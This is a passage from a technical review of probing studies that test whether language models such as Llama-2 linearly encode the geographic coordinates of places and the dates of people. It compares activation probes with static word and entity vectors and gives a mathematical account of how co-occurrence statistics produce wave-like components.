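A block hold-out tests the objection more directly. Suppose the researcher fits the example probe with an intercept but without Norway's cities. The Norway value is 0 for every city in the fitting set, so the penalty keeps the weight on that value at 0. The probe then places Oslo and Tromsø at 35 degrees, which is the average for Egypt and Italy and about the latitude of Crete. If Llama-2 had only unrelated country features, the probe should place the cities of any held-out country at the average position of the fitting set.

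Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time when training the probes, depending on the list. They scored the results by proximity error, the fraction of all the probe's estimates that are closer to an item's true position than the item's own estimate is. If a probe places 1,000 cities and 71 of the estimates are closer to the real Lima than the estimate for Lima is, Lima's proximity error is 0.071. Random placement scores 0.5. They chose this measure because an error of 500 kilometres matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

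They also left out whole types of name, such as all books or all natural places, to check whether a model stores the latitudes of cities along one direction and those of lakes along another, with the probe adding the two together. The table gives the average proximity errors for the 70B model.

| List | Block left out | Normal error | Error with block left out | Normal error by type | Error with type left out |
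|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for world places more than doubles when the probe's training data omits the country, but it stays well below 0.5. Larger models have no clear advantage on these unseen countries, even though the 70B model has a better R² on ordinary test items. The error is 0.170 for the 7B model and 0.156 for the 13B model.

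Random placement is an easy standard to beat, though. The country-feature account predicts that held-out places land near the average position. If the estimates were spread evenly over a disc, always choosing the centre would give a proximity error of about 0.29. Real places cluster, so the figure for the world list would differ, but the observed error of 0.164 is probably less of an improvement on what the country-feature account predicts than the comparison with 0.5 suggests.

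Leaving out a period did much less harm than leaving out a country, perhaps partly because a missing century usually has others on both sides, so the probe only has to fill a gap. Barenholtz held out larger blocks. R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19 when the death years were divided into five equal-sized blocks, and it was negative when a whole continent was missing.

The results by type suggest that different kinds of name mostly share the same directions. Works of art were the main exception, with an error of 0.271 when the probe had not been trained on them and 0.159 when it had. The rank correlation was still high, so the probe put the unseen works in roughly the right order but shifted them all in time. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that songs, films and books are not spread evenly over the decades. These results do not address the country-feature objection, because a lake in Norway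 would have the same Norway feature as Oslo.

### Why relative position survives

Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the probe's estimates for held-out countries. Most of the estimated centres were in the right direction from the average position of the fitting set, but at the wrong distance. They concluded that the probe was reading information the model had learned about relative position, but that the probe itself had memorised the conversion into degrees.

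We can see how this can happen by adding a fourth value to the three countries' invented activations. It measures how far north a country is, in the model's own units: 1 for Egypt, 2 for Italy and 3 for Norway. If we leave out Norway and fit the probe again with a very small penalty, the probe has to account for a difference of 16 degrees between Egypt and Italy. Ridge regression penalizes one large weight more than several small ones, so it splits the difference equally among the northward value and the two country features. Each step north then adds 5.3 degrees, when it should add about 16.

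Norway is one and a half steps north of the average of Egypt and Italy, so its estimated latitude is 35 + 1.5 × 5.3, or about 43 degrees. This is on the correct side of that average but 22 degrees south of the true average for Oslo and Tromsø. If Norway is in the fitting set, the weight on its own feature adds the missing 22 degrees.

The same arithmetic shows why Gurnee and Tegmark call their result only weak evidence. If the northward value is replaced with a yes-or-no feature for Europe, which is 1 for Italy and Norway and 0 for Egypt, the probe again gives the shared value a weight of 5.3 and now places Norway at about 38 degrees. The prediction for Norway moves north even though nothing in the activations measures latitude. A hierarchy of regional features that cross national borders could therefore produce the right directions for many countries without any continuous coordinate, and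 the hold-outs do not rule this out.

### The conjecture of a hierarchical mesh

Gurnee and Tegmark proposed a structure between country features and coordinates, which they called a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and districts, and would represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. A town a quarter of the way from a reference point at 60 degrees to another at 64 might have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which give 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 64 = 61 degrees. Larger models would have more points and finer scales. They did not test this proposal. They also conjectured that such representations belong to a fuller causal model of the world.

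The Llama-2 activations contain a little geographic information finer than country features. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the estimated and true positions, and the remainders correlated at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in the 7B model.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) examined the same model's activations for US places and for songs, films and books. Its method searches for the functions of position that a linear probe can predict best, rather than predicting a chosen quantity such as latitude. The best of these functions was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and in each layer three functions were clearly more predictable than the rest. Their predictability rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as in the original experiments.

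When Modell recombined the 32 best functions so that each covered as small an area as possible, many of them picked out a single state. The same procedure on release dates separated the decades. A linear probe can therefore roughly tell which state a place is in, as the objection requires. But the recombination only redescribes the same set of functions, which can be written either as smooth variation across the country or as a patchwork of states. A mesh would also look much the same, so this result does not show which description matches what the model computes.

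### Tests on newer models

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) ran a related test on seven newer or larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3 and gpt-oss-120b. They probed for positions in the night sky instead of on Earth, using 85 stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects such as galaxies. Their prompts were about neighbouring objects and didn't mention coordinates, for example "in star atlases X lies close to". They fitted probes to the top eight principal components with one object left out at a time, then estimated that object's position on a sphere. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees.

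Leaving out one star is a much weaker test than leaving out a country, because Orion and Rigel are still in the fitting set when Betelgeuse is missing. However, the probe is unlikely to have built its map of the sky from unrelated labels, since eight components cannot hold 88 independent constellation features.

The prompt mattered far more than it had for places on Earth. With general prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the signal almost disappeared from the top eight components. The model also uses the activation at the end of a prompt about neighbours to predict the next word, which will often be a neighbour's name. Two stars with the same likely answers could therefore get similar activations even if the model has no persistent map of the sky.

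The exception was gpt-oss-120b, in which the probes found little. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed more than 70 percent of the objects within one degree. A weak probe result therefore does not show that a model lacks the information.

Commercial systems rarely give access to activations, but some companies sell embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used several of these, including models from OpenAI and Google, in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They took a few early and a few late texts, subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's to get a direction, and ranked the remaining texts along it. Without fitting any weights, this method put presidential State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate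 chronological order. The speeches name the wars and politicians of their time, so dating them is easier than dating a person from a name alone.

Knowledge of individual cities may still be limited in smaller recent models. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B did worse than random sampling on a captioning task about locations in cities, before any extra training on those locations. Google's Gemma 4 did only slightly better. The task measured the models' output, not what a probe could decode, but the results give little support to the idea that models of this size develop detailed city maps without such training.

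### Smaller models and the frequency of country names

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, asked how small a model could be and still yield a map. They put each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list into the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed the last token of the name. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, Pythia, Llama-2 and several other models, in a range of sizes.

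Even the smallest models gave a blurred but recognisable map, and accuracy rose steadily with size within each family. But the large BERT, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as big. The multilingual XLM-R did worse than comparable models, although its training text presumably covered more of the world.

Larger models also have longer activations, so their probes have more weights. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, which doubled the number of weights without adding information. The scores fell slightly, but a copy gives the probe no new directions to use, so this control is weaker than it looks. Barenholtz made a fairer comparison by reducing each model's activations to 300 components. Llama-2-7B still scored higher than Pythia-2.8B for latitude, with an R² of 0.86 against 0.74, although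 the two models also differ in their training text.

Accuracy improved on every continent as models grew, but unevenly. Godey and colleagues measured the inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, and found that it increased with model size. They concluded that larger models are more geographically biased. But the coefficient depends on ratios. Suppose a larger model reduces the average errors in two countries from 10 and 20 to 4 and 10. Users in both countries would be better off, and the gap between the errors would shrink from 10 to 6, but the Gini coefficient would rise because the second country's error would be 2.5 times the first's instead of twice.

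They then searched the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, for the source of the unevenness. In a sample of 3.5 million documents, they found 15 million mentions of country names. They counted countries instead of individual places because place names are often ambiguous. Fully, for instance, is a town in Switzerland. Probes made smaller errors for places in countries that were mentioned more often, though the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. The population of the place made no difference.

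We would expect this link if the geography comes from the training text, but the list of places could also explain it. The list is drawn from English Wikipedia, so it probably includes more places from countries that English text mentions often. The probe would then have more training examples from those countries and could locate places there more accurately, even if the model represented every country equally well.

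## The same test on fixed word vectors

A probe's score is hard to judge without a simpler baseline. Belinkov's review describes two common ones, which fit the same probe to a network with random weights or to static word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark reported no scores for static vectors. They described earlier work on word vectors as limited, saying it covered a few hundred well-known cities and found weak correlations. That description does not quite fit the study by Gupta and colleagues, which used 1,645 cities. Liétard and colleagues had also found Word2Vec about as accurate as the small language models of the time.

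Barenholtz ran the missing comparison, testing fixed word vectors alongside activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on the original lists of world places and historical figures. The names, the split into fitting and test sets, and the ridge probe stayed the same, and only the probe's input changed.

### Averaging the words in a name

The simplest replacement for an activation is a ready-made word vector of 300 numbers. Barenholtz used three sets: Word2Vec, whose training consists of predicting a word's neighbours; GloVe, which fits a table of co-occurrence counts; and fastText, a later method that can also draw on fragments of words. Most names on the lists contain several words, so the probe received the average of their vectors:

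$$v_{\text{name}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v_{w_k}$$

The vector for "Caspian Sea" is halfway between those for "Caspian" and "Sea". If none of a name's words is in the vocabulary, the name drops out of the test. GloVe covered 85 percent of the place names and 98 percent of the people's names.

Averaging word vectors discards word order and mixes in associations unrelated to the place. For example, the vector for "Iowa's Dallas County" is partly made from the vector for "Dallas", a word that mostly appears in text about Texas. Even so, the averaged vectors reached an R² for world places of 0.50 (GloVe), 0.56 (Word2Vec) and 0.59 (fastText), compared with the 0.88 that Gurnee and Tegmark had published for Llama-2-7B. For year of death, the three scores were 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.79 for Llama-2-7B.

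These numbers are less impressive given that Garg's spelling counts scored 0.61 on world places. Both the letter counts and the averaged word vectors of a Portuguese or Welsh name can reveal its region. The averaged vectors may mostly reflect which language a name comes from, so they are weak evidence that text associations contain a map.

### One vector for each place or person

Barenholtz's stronger test used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a tool that Yamada, Asai and colleagues describe in *Wikipedia2Vec* (2018). It gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, so the Swiss town of Fully has a different list of numbers from the adverb "fully".

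The tool starts with arbitrary vectors and adjusts them until each item's vector is good at predicting the items that occur near it. The probability it assigns to a neighbour $c$ of an entity $e$ is

$$P(c \mid e) = \frac{\exp(v_e \cdot u_c)}{\sum_{o} \exp(v_e \cdot u_o)}$$

Here $v_e$ is the entity's vector, $u_c$ is a second vector that the tool keeps for each possible neighbour, and the sum runs over everything in the vocabulary. The probability is high when $v_e$ and $u_c$ point the same way. An entity's neighbours are the words around hyperlinks to its article and the other articles that link to it or that it links to. The tool trains ordinary word vectors at the same time, in the same space.

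Entity vectors exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the people. The table compares scores on roughly those items. Where it gives two scores for coordinates, latitude comes first.

| What the probe received | R², coordinates | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.53 |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.80 |
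| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.82 |

The entity vectors do as well as Pythia on coordinates and better on year of death, where they nearly match Llama-2. They also score well above the spelling counts, so they must contain geographic information beyond what the spelling of the names provides. Barenholtz concludes that they close most of the gap between averaged word vectors and language models.

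That is a fair description of the R² scores but a generous one of the distances. The median error was 2,448 kilometres with entity vectors, about the distance from Paris to Moscow, and 758 with Llama-2. Entity vectors leave 0.21 of the variation unexplained and Llama-2 leaves about 0.1. Because R² uses squared errors, this factor of two corresponds to a factor of only 1.4 in distance, yet the medians differ by a factor of more than three. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest errors, so the Llama-2 probe probably places most names fairly well and a few on the wrong side of the world, while the entity-vector probe misplaces nearly all of them by a moderate distance.

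Restricting the comparison to items with an entity vector also raises every score above what it would be on the whole list. For places without one, Llama-2's R² for latitude was 0.70 instead of 0.89, and GloVe's was 0.34 instead of 0.48. The drop is about as large for the language models as for the averaged word vectors, so the restriction favours neither.

### How much a country label explains

No Llama-2 probe does as well as the average position of a place's true country, which, as noted earlier, gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97. A standard identity shows why the country label is so powerful:

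$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 \;=\; \sum_i (\bar y_{g(i)}-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{g(i)})^2$$

The left side is the total variation in, say, latitude. In the first sum on the right, $\bar y_{g(i)}$ is the average latitude of place $i$'s country, so this sum measures how far apart the countries are. The last sum measures how far places lie from their own country's average, and on the world list it makes up only 3 or 4 percent of the total. A probe that predicted the country average for every place would therefore still explain 96 or 97 percent of the variation.

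The probes did much worse within countries. With each country's average subtracted, Pythia's estimates correlated with the true positions at only 0.20 for latitude and 0.12 for longitude, against 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B. Every representation ordered places poorly within countries and people even more poorly within centuries, where Llama-2 scored 0.12 and GloVe 0.05. Barenholtz infers that the language models' advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Richer word associations could be expected to improve this coarse sorting.

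The inference about countries needs care because there is so little variation within countries that a score could hardly rise from 0.5 to 0.9 unless the estimates moved closer to the right country. A model with a perfectly smooth map of the Earth and a model with only a list of country labels would both show this pattern. The low correlations within countries are better evidence, since a smooth and accurate map should have produced high ones.

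For dates, the century result is close to a tautology. A century label gives an R² of 0.996, but a century is a very narrow slice of a list that spans nearly three thousand years. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29, while the death years of the people with entity vectors have one of 482. The share of variation inside centuries should then be about

$$\left(\frac{29}{482}\right)^2 \approx 0.004$$

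which leaves 0.996. Placing someone in the right century is very nearly the same as dating them, so it is odd to call it coarse. A division into three eras, with breaks at AD 500 and 1400, is a more useful test of coarseness. The era label alone gives 0.80, well above GloVe's 0.50. After Barenholtz subtracted each era's average from the GloVe vectors, what remained predicted year of death with an R² of 0.04. The most it could have reached was about 0.20, so the word averages do contain a little chronology finer than eras.

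### Removing the country from the activations

Removing country information from the activations tests more directly how much a probe depends on it. Barenholtz used ridge regression to predict every activation value from the place's country, subtracted the predictions, and fitted a new probe to the residuals. R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.88 to 0.01 for latitude and 0.00 for longitude. But the new probe ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Pythia's within-country correlations also rose, to 0.47 and 0.49.

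A probe with no predictive power can still be better at something, as the six cities from the earlier example show. Suppose that deleting the country leaves an invented model with only one piece of information, exactly how far north each city is of its country's average latitude. The best a probe can do is add that difference to the average latitude of all six cities, which is 45 degrees.

| City | True latitude | Country's average | Estimate after removal |
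|---|---|---|---|
| Aswan | 24 | 27 | 42 |
| Cairo | 30 | 27 | 48 |
| Naples | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Milan | 45 | 43 | 47 |
| Oslo | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| Tromsø | 70 | 65 | 50 |

Within each country, the estimates place cities exactly right relative to one another, so the correlation is 1. But they are useless as a map because they put Oslo south of Aswan, and R² is 0.05. Only 5% of the variation lies within the three countries rather than between them, so no probe could do better with the information left.

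On the real list the ceiling is lower, at 0.03 or 0.04, and the ordering is imperfect. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30 percent of the variation within countries, and

$$0.55^2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.01$$

which is the score that remained. The correlation within countries probably rose because the original probe had to fit the large differences between countries, and the weights that did so disturbed the order inside each one. Once those differences were gone, the probe could use all its weights on the small ones.

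The collapse of R² supports Barenholtz's argument because it confirms that the published maps depend almost entirely on information that a country label also contains. Someone who believes in an internal map can point to the 0.55, since pure country features would have left nothing behind. A single set of weights, shared by all countries, still sorts places from south to north, and does about equally well in the other coordinate. This is stronger evidence of fine geography in the activations than the original 0.35 was.

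However, it does not show a continuous map. The test places come from the same countries as the places used for fitting, so features for provinces and regions could produce the same result. A probe with 4,096 weights could learn that Lombardy is in the north of Italy and Calabria is in the south. A harder test would be to fit the new probe without Italy and then use it to order Italian towns, because it could not have learned the position of each Italian region during fitting.

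Barenholtz also tested how much of the remaining order overlaps with word vectors. After country was removed, a further regression removed whatever the averaged GloVe vectors could still predict in Llama-2's activations. The correlations within countries fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, whereas removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So the averaged word vectors contain some of this finer geography but lack most of it, at least in a form that a linear map can find. Adding the word vectors to the full activations did not improve the probe. For people, the order within centuries was weak to begin with (0.13) and nearly vanished after the removal (0.03). Barenholtz did not repeat the removal with entity vectors, which might account for more.

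Processing a name in context improves the models' scores. Most of the improvement comes from what the layers compute beyond gathering the name's tokens in one place, because averaging the tokens' vectors before the first layer does not close the gap with later layers. This improvement, too, is mainly in identifying the right country and century.

### Whole continents and periods left out

Gurnee and Tegmark had found that a probe fitted without a country could still place it in roughly the right direction. But the fitting set usually still included that country's neighbours. Barenholtz removed the neighbours as well, by fitting each probe to four continents and testing it on the fifth.

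| What the probe received | Latitude, random test items | Latitude, continent left out | Longitude, random test items | Longitude, continent left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.55 | −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 | −0.31 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.64 |

The errors behind these scores are large. When the Americas were missing, the Llama-2 probe's median error was 152 degrees of longitude, about the difference between Chicago and western Pakistan. For Europe, it was 34 degrees of latitude. The probe did better where a continent's coordinates fell within the range of the others. Its median error for Asia's latitude, for example, was 6.5 degrees.

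A score below zero is easier to get in this test than it looks. Someone who always guessed the average of the four remaining groups would score below zero too, because leaving a group out shifts that average away from it. With five groups of equal size, the guess misses the absent group's average by 1.25 times that group's distance from the overall average, and squaring turns this into 1.56. If 80 percent of the variation lies between the groups, for example,

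$$R^2 = 1 - (0.20 + 1.56 \times 0.80) \approx -0.45$$

The continents differ in size, so this is only a rough guide to the table. Still, no representation, whether from a language model or word vectors, locates an unseen continent clearly better than guessing.

The results for periods were different. With one of Barenholtz's five blocks of death years left out of training, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and −0.11 for GloVe. All three are probably better than guessing, and Llama-2's is much better. The probe was much better at filling a gap between periods it had been trained on than at extending to earlier or later ones. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe. The errors were far larger at the ends, at 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 for those who died after 1814.

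These results are evidence against a strong reading of the original paper, in which a single latitude direction works everywhere on Earth and the probe finds it. If that were so, a probe fitted on the rest of the world should also work in Europe. But its failure there does not prove that no such direction exists. As the example with the northward value showed, ridge regression can give a real coordinate too little weight when regional features in the fitting set also help predict latitude.

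### Which words the coordinates depend on

Word vectors are easier to decompose than activations, so Barenholtz could test which kinds of vocabulary the coordinate probe relied on. For each category, such as country names, the procedure finds up to 20 directions along which the vectors for those words vary most, removes these directions from every place's vector, and refits the probe. The control repeats this with 200 random sets of words, matched to the category in number, frequency and other properties.

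Deleting the directions for country names had the largest effect. It lowered GloVe's R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times the drop for matched random words (0.032), and for longitude by 0.091, compared with 0.055 for the random words. The drop for latitude was 0.053 for names of regions and continents and 0.019 for words about climate and weather, both more than their controls. Economic and cultural vocabulary had no effect beyond chance, and neither did words for compass directions, although Gatti and colleagues had recovered a rough latitude from them.

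These losses are all small compared with the starting scores of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. An earlier version of the paper attributed far more to such words. On a much smaller set of cities, deleting the country-name directions lowered the latitude score by 0.41, and deleting six categories together lowered it from 0.71 to 0.27. Barenholtz removed the city analysis in the October 2026 revision. On the longer list, the geography is spread widely over the vectors, and no small set of telltale words accounts for it.

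### How fair the comparison is

Each entity vector is already linked to a specific place or person, an advantage the models lack. Llama-2 receives only the string "Fully" or "Dallas County" and has to work out the referent from its tokens. Barenholtz accepts this and describes the result as an "existence proof" that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's score once the referent is known. Averaged word vectors have a disadvantage because they ignore word order and don't distinguish between places or people with the same name, so their scores probably underestimate what associations between words can support.

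The entity vectors have a further advantage because they come from Wikipedia, as do the lists of places. The tool skips tables and information boxes, including the coordinates printed there, but it uses hyperlinks. These contain more information than which words occur together. For example, when an editor links a village to its district, the link records a fact about where the village is.

Yamada and colleagues found that the vectors' rank correlation with human ratings of how closely entities are related was 0.71 when they were trained with the link graph and 0.61 when they were trained without it. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, tested eight kinds of entity vector and found that Wikipedia2Vec was one of the two best at detecting whether two entities are related, which they attributed to its training on links. The score of 0.79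 for coordinates therefore cannot be attributed to word co-occurrence alone. Yamada and colleagues also made English vectors without the link graph, so a researcher could measure how much of the score depends on the links.

Barenholtz acknowledges that model size also limits the comparison. The largest language model tested was Llama-2-7B, while the original claims rested mainly on the 70-billion-parameter version, and both are now far behind current models. Godey and colleagues found that probes become steadily more accurate as models grow, so a larger model would probably beat static vectors by a wider margin. It is harder to predict whether the extra accuracy would be of a different kind. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, the 70B model was no better than the smaller ones at placing unseen countries, but that is weak evidence about a 2026 model.

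The amount of training text also complicates the comparison between models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that Llama-2 did much better than Pythia because its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. More text would improve a table of associations, but it would also give a model more information for building a map, so the gap is consistent with either explanation.

Barenholtz argues that decoding alone cannot establish that language models have internal models of the world, but does not claim that they lack them. The comparison also does not show whether Llama-2 uses its place information, since a static vector has no output to change. Barenholtz recommends that researchers report results for static vectors alongside every probe, and look for cases where the correct answer differs from what the words usually suggest. Moscow, Idaho, would be one such case. The static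 vector for "Moscow" indicates Russia whatever the sentence is about, while a model that tracks location should place this Moscow in Idaho.

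## Why co-occurrence makes coordinates linearly readable

Barenholtz showed that a linear probe can read coordinates from fixed vectors learned from text, but not how the vectors come to encode them. Karkada and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. If the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between the places or dates they name, word vectors vary in smooth waves across the map or timeline, and a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a coordinate.

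### The table behind word vectors

The explanation starts from a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Each cell compares how often two words appear together with what chance would produce. The usual measure is the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, the quantity from the Copenhagen and Malmö example, which researchers call pointwise mutual information. Karkada and colleagues use a close relative:

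$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\frac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)}$$

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the actual and chance values. For two words that co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance, $M^\star$ is 0.40 and the pointwise mutual information is 0.41. The measures differ more for strong associations. Copenhagen and Malmö co-occurred 100 times as often as chance, so their $M^\star$ is 1.96 and their pointwise mutual information is 4.6. Because $M^\star$ is always between −2 and 2, a few extreme pairs cannot dominate the results.

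Karkada and colleagues filled in the table for the 25,000 most frequent words, using 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight.

Levy and Goldberg had shown in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce the table of pointwise mutual information if its vectors could be as long as necessary. Real vectors are much shorter. In earlier work, Karkada and other co-authors found that word2vec approximately solves this problem:

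$$\min_W \; \|W W^\top - M^\star\|^2$$

Each row of $W$ is one word's vector, so each entry of $WW^\top$ is the dot product of two words' vectors. Training brings this dot product close to the pair's value in the table. The vectors cannot match every value, because there are 25,000 words and only a few hundred numbers per word. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation keeps the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

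An eigenvector is a pattern, with one number per word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table and changes only in scale. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. Take an invented vocabulary of four words:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

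The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying the winter row by this pattern gives 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The summer and autumn rows give −0.9 and 0. The result is 0.9 times the original pattern, so the pattern's eigenvalue is 0.9. The contrast between spring and autumn, (0, 1, 0, −1), also has an eigenvalue of 0.9, while the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.3. The remaining pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, but it has the same value for every season, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average vector.

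To get the word vectors, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first two coordinates are (0.67, 0) for winter, (0, 0.67) for spring, (−0.67, 0) for summer and (0, −0.67) for autumn. These are the corners of a square in calendar order, although nothing in the method refers to a calendar. A third coordinate alternates between 0.27 and −0.27, and training drops it if the vectors have room for only two.

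### When only distance matters

The seasons form a ring because every row of the table is the row above it moved along by one place. Karkada and colleagues call this regularity translation symmetry. They write it as

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, \tilde{C}(\text{distance between } x_i \text{ and } x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the position of whatever word $i$ names and $\tilde{C}$ is some function of distance. Under this condition, January and February co-occur as strongly, relative to chance, as July and August. The table $M^\star$ then also depends only on distance, through a function $C$. In Wikipedia, this was approximately true of months and of years, and the association weakened roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

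Such a table always has waves as its eigenvectors if the words are evenly spaced around a ring. To see why, give the word at each position $x$ the value $\sin(kx)$, where a larger $k$ means a faster wave, and multiply this pattern by the table. The words at a distance $a$ on either side of $x$ contribute

$$C(a)\sin(k(x+a)) + C(a)\sin(k(x-a)) = 2\,C(a)\cos(ka)\,\sin(kx)$$

The right-hand side is the original wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on $x$. The same is true at every other distance, so the whole product is the wave times

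$$\lambda(k) = C(0) + 2\sum_{a>0} C(a)\cos(ka)$$

This is the wave's eigenvalue. (A word exactly opposite $x$ on the ring counts only once.) The step works because translation symmetry ensures that the words on both sides of $x$ have the same weight $C(a)$.

The formula also shows why slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. In a slow wave, nearby words have nearly the same value, so $\cos(ka)$ is close to 1 at the short distances where $C$ is large, and the contributions add up. In a fast wave, the values change sign over short distances, and the contributions largely cancel. If $C$ falls exponentially with distance, by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) over half the length of the ring, the second wave has 27 percent of the first wave's eigenvalue and the third has 12 percent. Short word vectors therefore keep the slow waves and lose the fast ones. The order could be different for another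 $C$. For example, if writers mentioned towns mainly alongside other towns exactly 500 kilometres away, a fast wave could have one of the largest eigenvalues.

### From waves to coordinates

A linear probe has to turn these waves into a position. On a ring whose positions run from −1 to 1, a classical formula expresses position as a sum of waves:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

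This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it. The variance of the $n$th term is $2/(\pi^2n^2)$ and the variance of $x$ is 1/3, so the $n$th wave accounts for a share of $6/(\pi^2n^2)$. The first $N$ waves together account for

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{N^2}\right)$$

| Waves | Principal components needed | Share of variance in position |
|---|---|---|
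| 1 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.94 |

Each sine wave takes two components because it comes with a cosine of the same frequency, and the cosine does not help with position. The share rises slowly after the first few waves because position jumps from 1 back to −1 where the ring closes, and smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly.

With an exponential $C$, the probe does not need extreme weights. The faster waves are weaker in the word vectors, but they also contribute less to the sum, in nearly the same proportion. The penalty on large weights in ridge regression therefore interferes little with the probe.

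Karkada and colleagues generalised this argument to maps and to any number of components. For $r$ components, the best probe leaves a share of variance unexplained, $\varepsilon^2$, which equals 1 − R². If there are many words, this share is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{12}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{r-1} \;\;\text{(one dimension)}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{r/\pi}-1/\sqrt{2}} \;\;\text{(two dimensions)}$$

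With 100 components, this bound limits the unexplained share to about 1 percent on a timeline and 12 percent on a map. In $D$ dimensions, the bound shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, so halving it takes about twice as many components in one dimension but four times as many in two. A map needs more because many of the waves run diagonally, and only those running exactly north–south help with latitude. This scaling is one reason R² rose slowly when Gurnee and Tegmark gave their Llama-2 probes more principal components, although the components that separated types of name probably contributed too.

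The error law assumes that slow waves come first and that the timeline or map repeats at its edges. It also describes how closely the best fit matches the words used to make it, not how well it predicts new ones.

Historical time does not repeat. For an open line with an exponential $C$, Karkada and colleagues proved that the components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and each wave fits the line's two ends separately. The slowest one satisfies

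$$\tan k = -\sigma k$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which $C$ falls by a factor of $e$, on a line running from −1 to 1. If $\sigma$ is 1, $k$ is about 2.03 instead of the ring's 3.14. The first component then rises along most of the line and turns down only slightly near the end. By itself it accounts for 95 percent of the variance in position, compared with 61 percent for the first wave on a ring, because an open line has no jump to reproduce.

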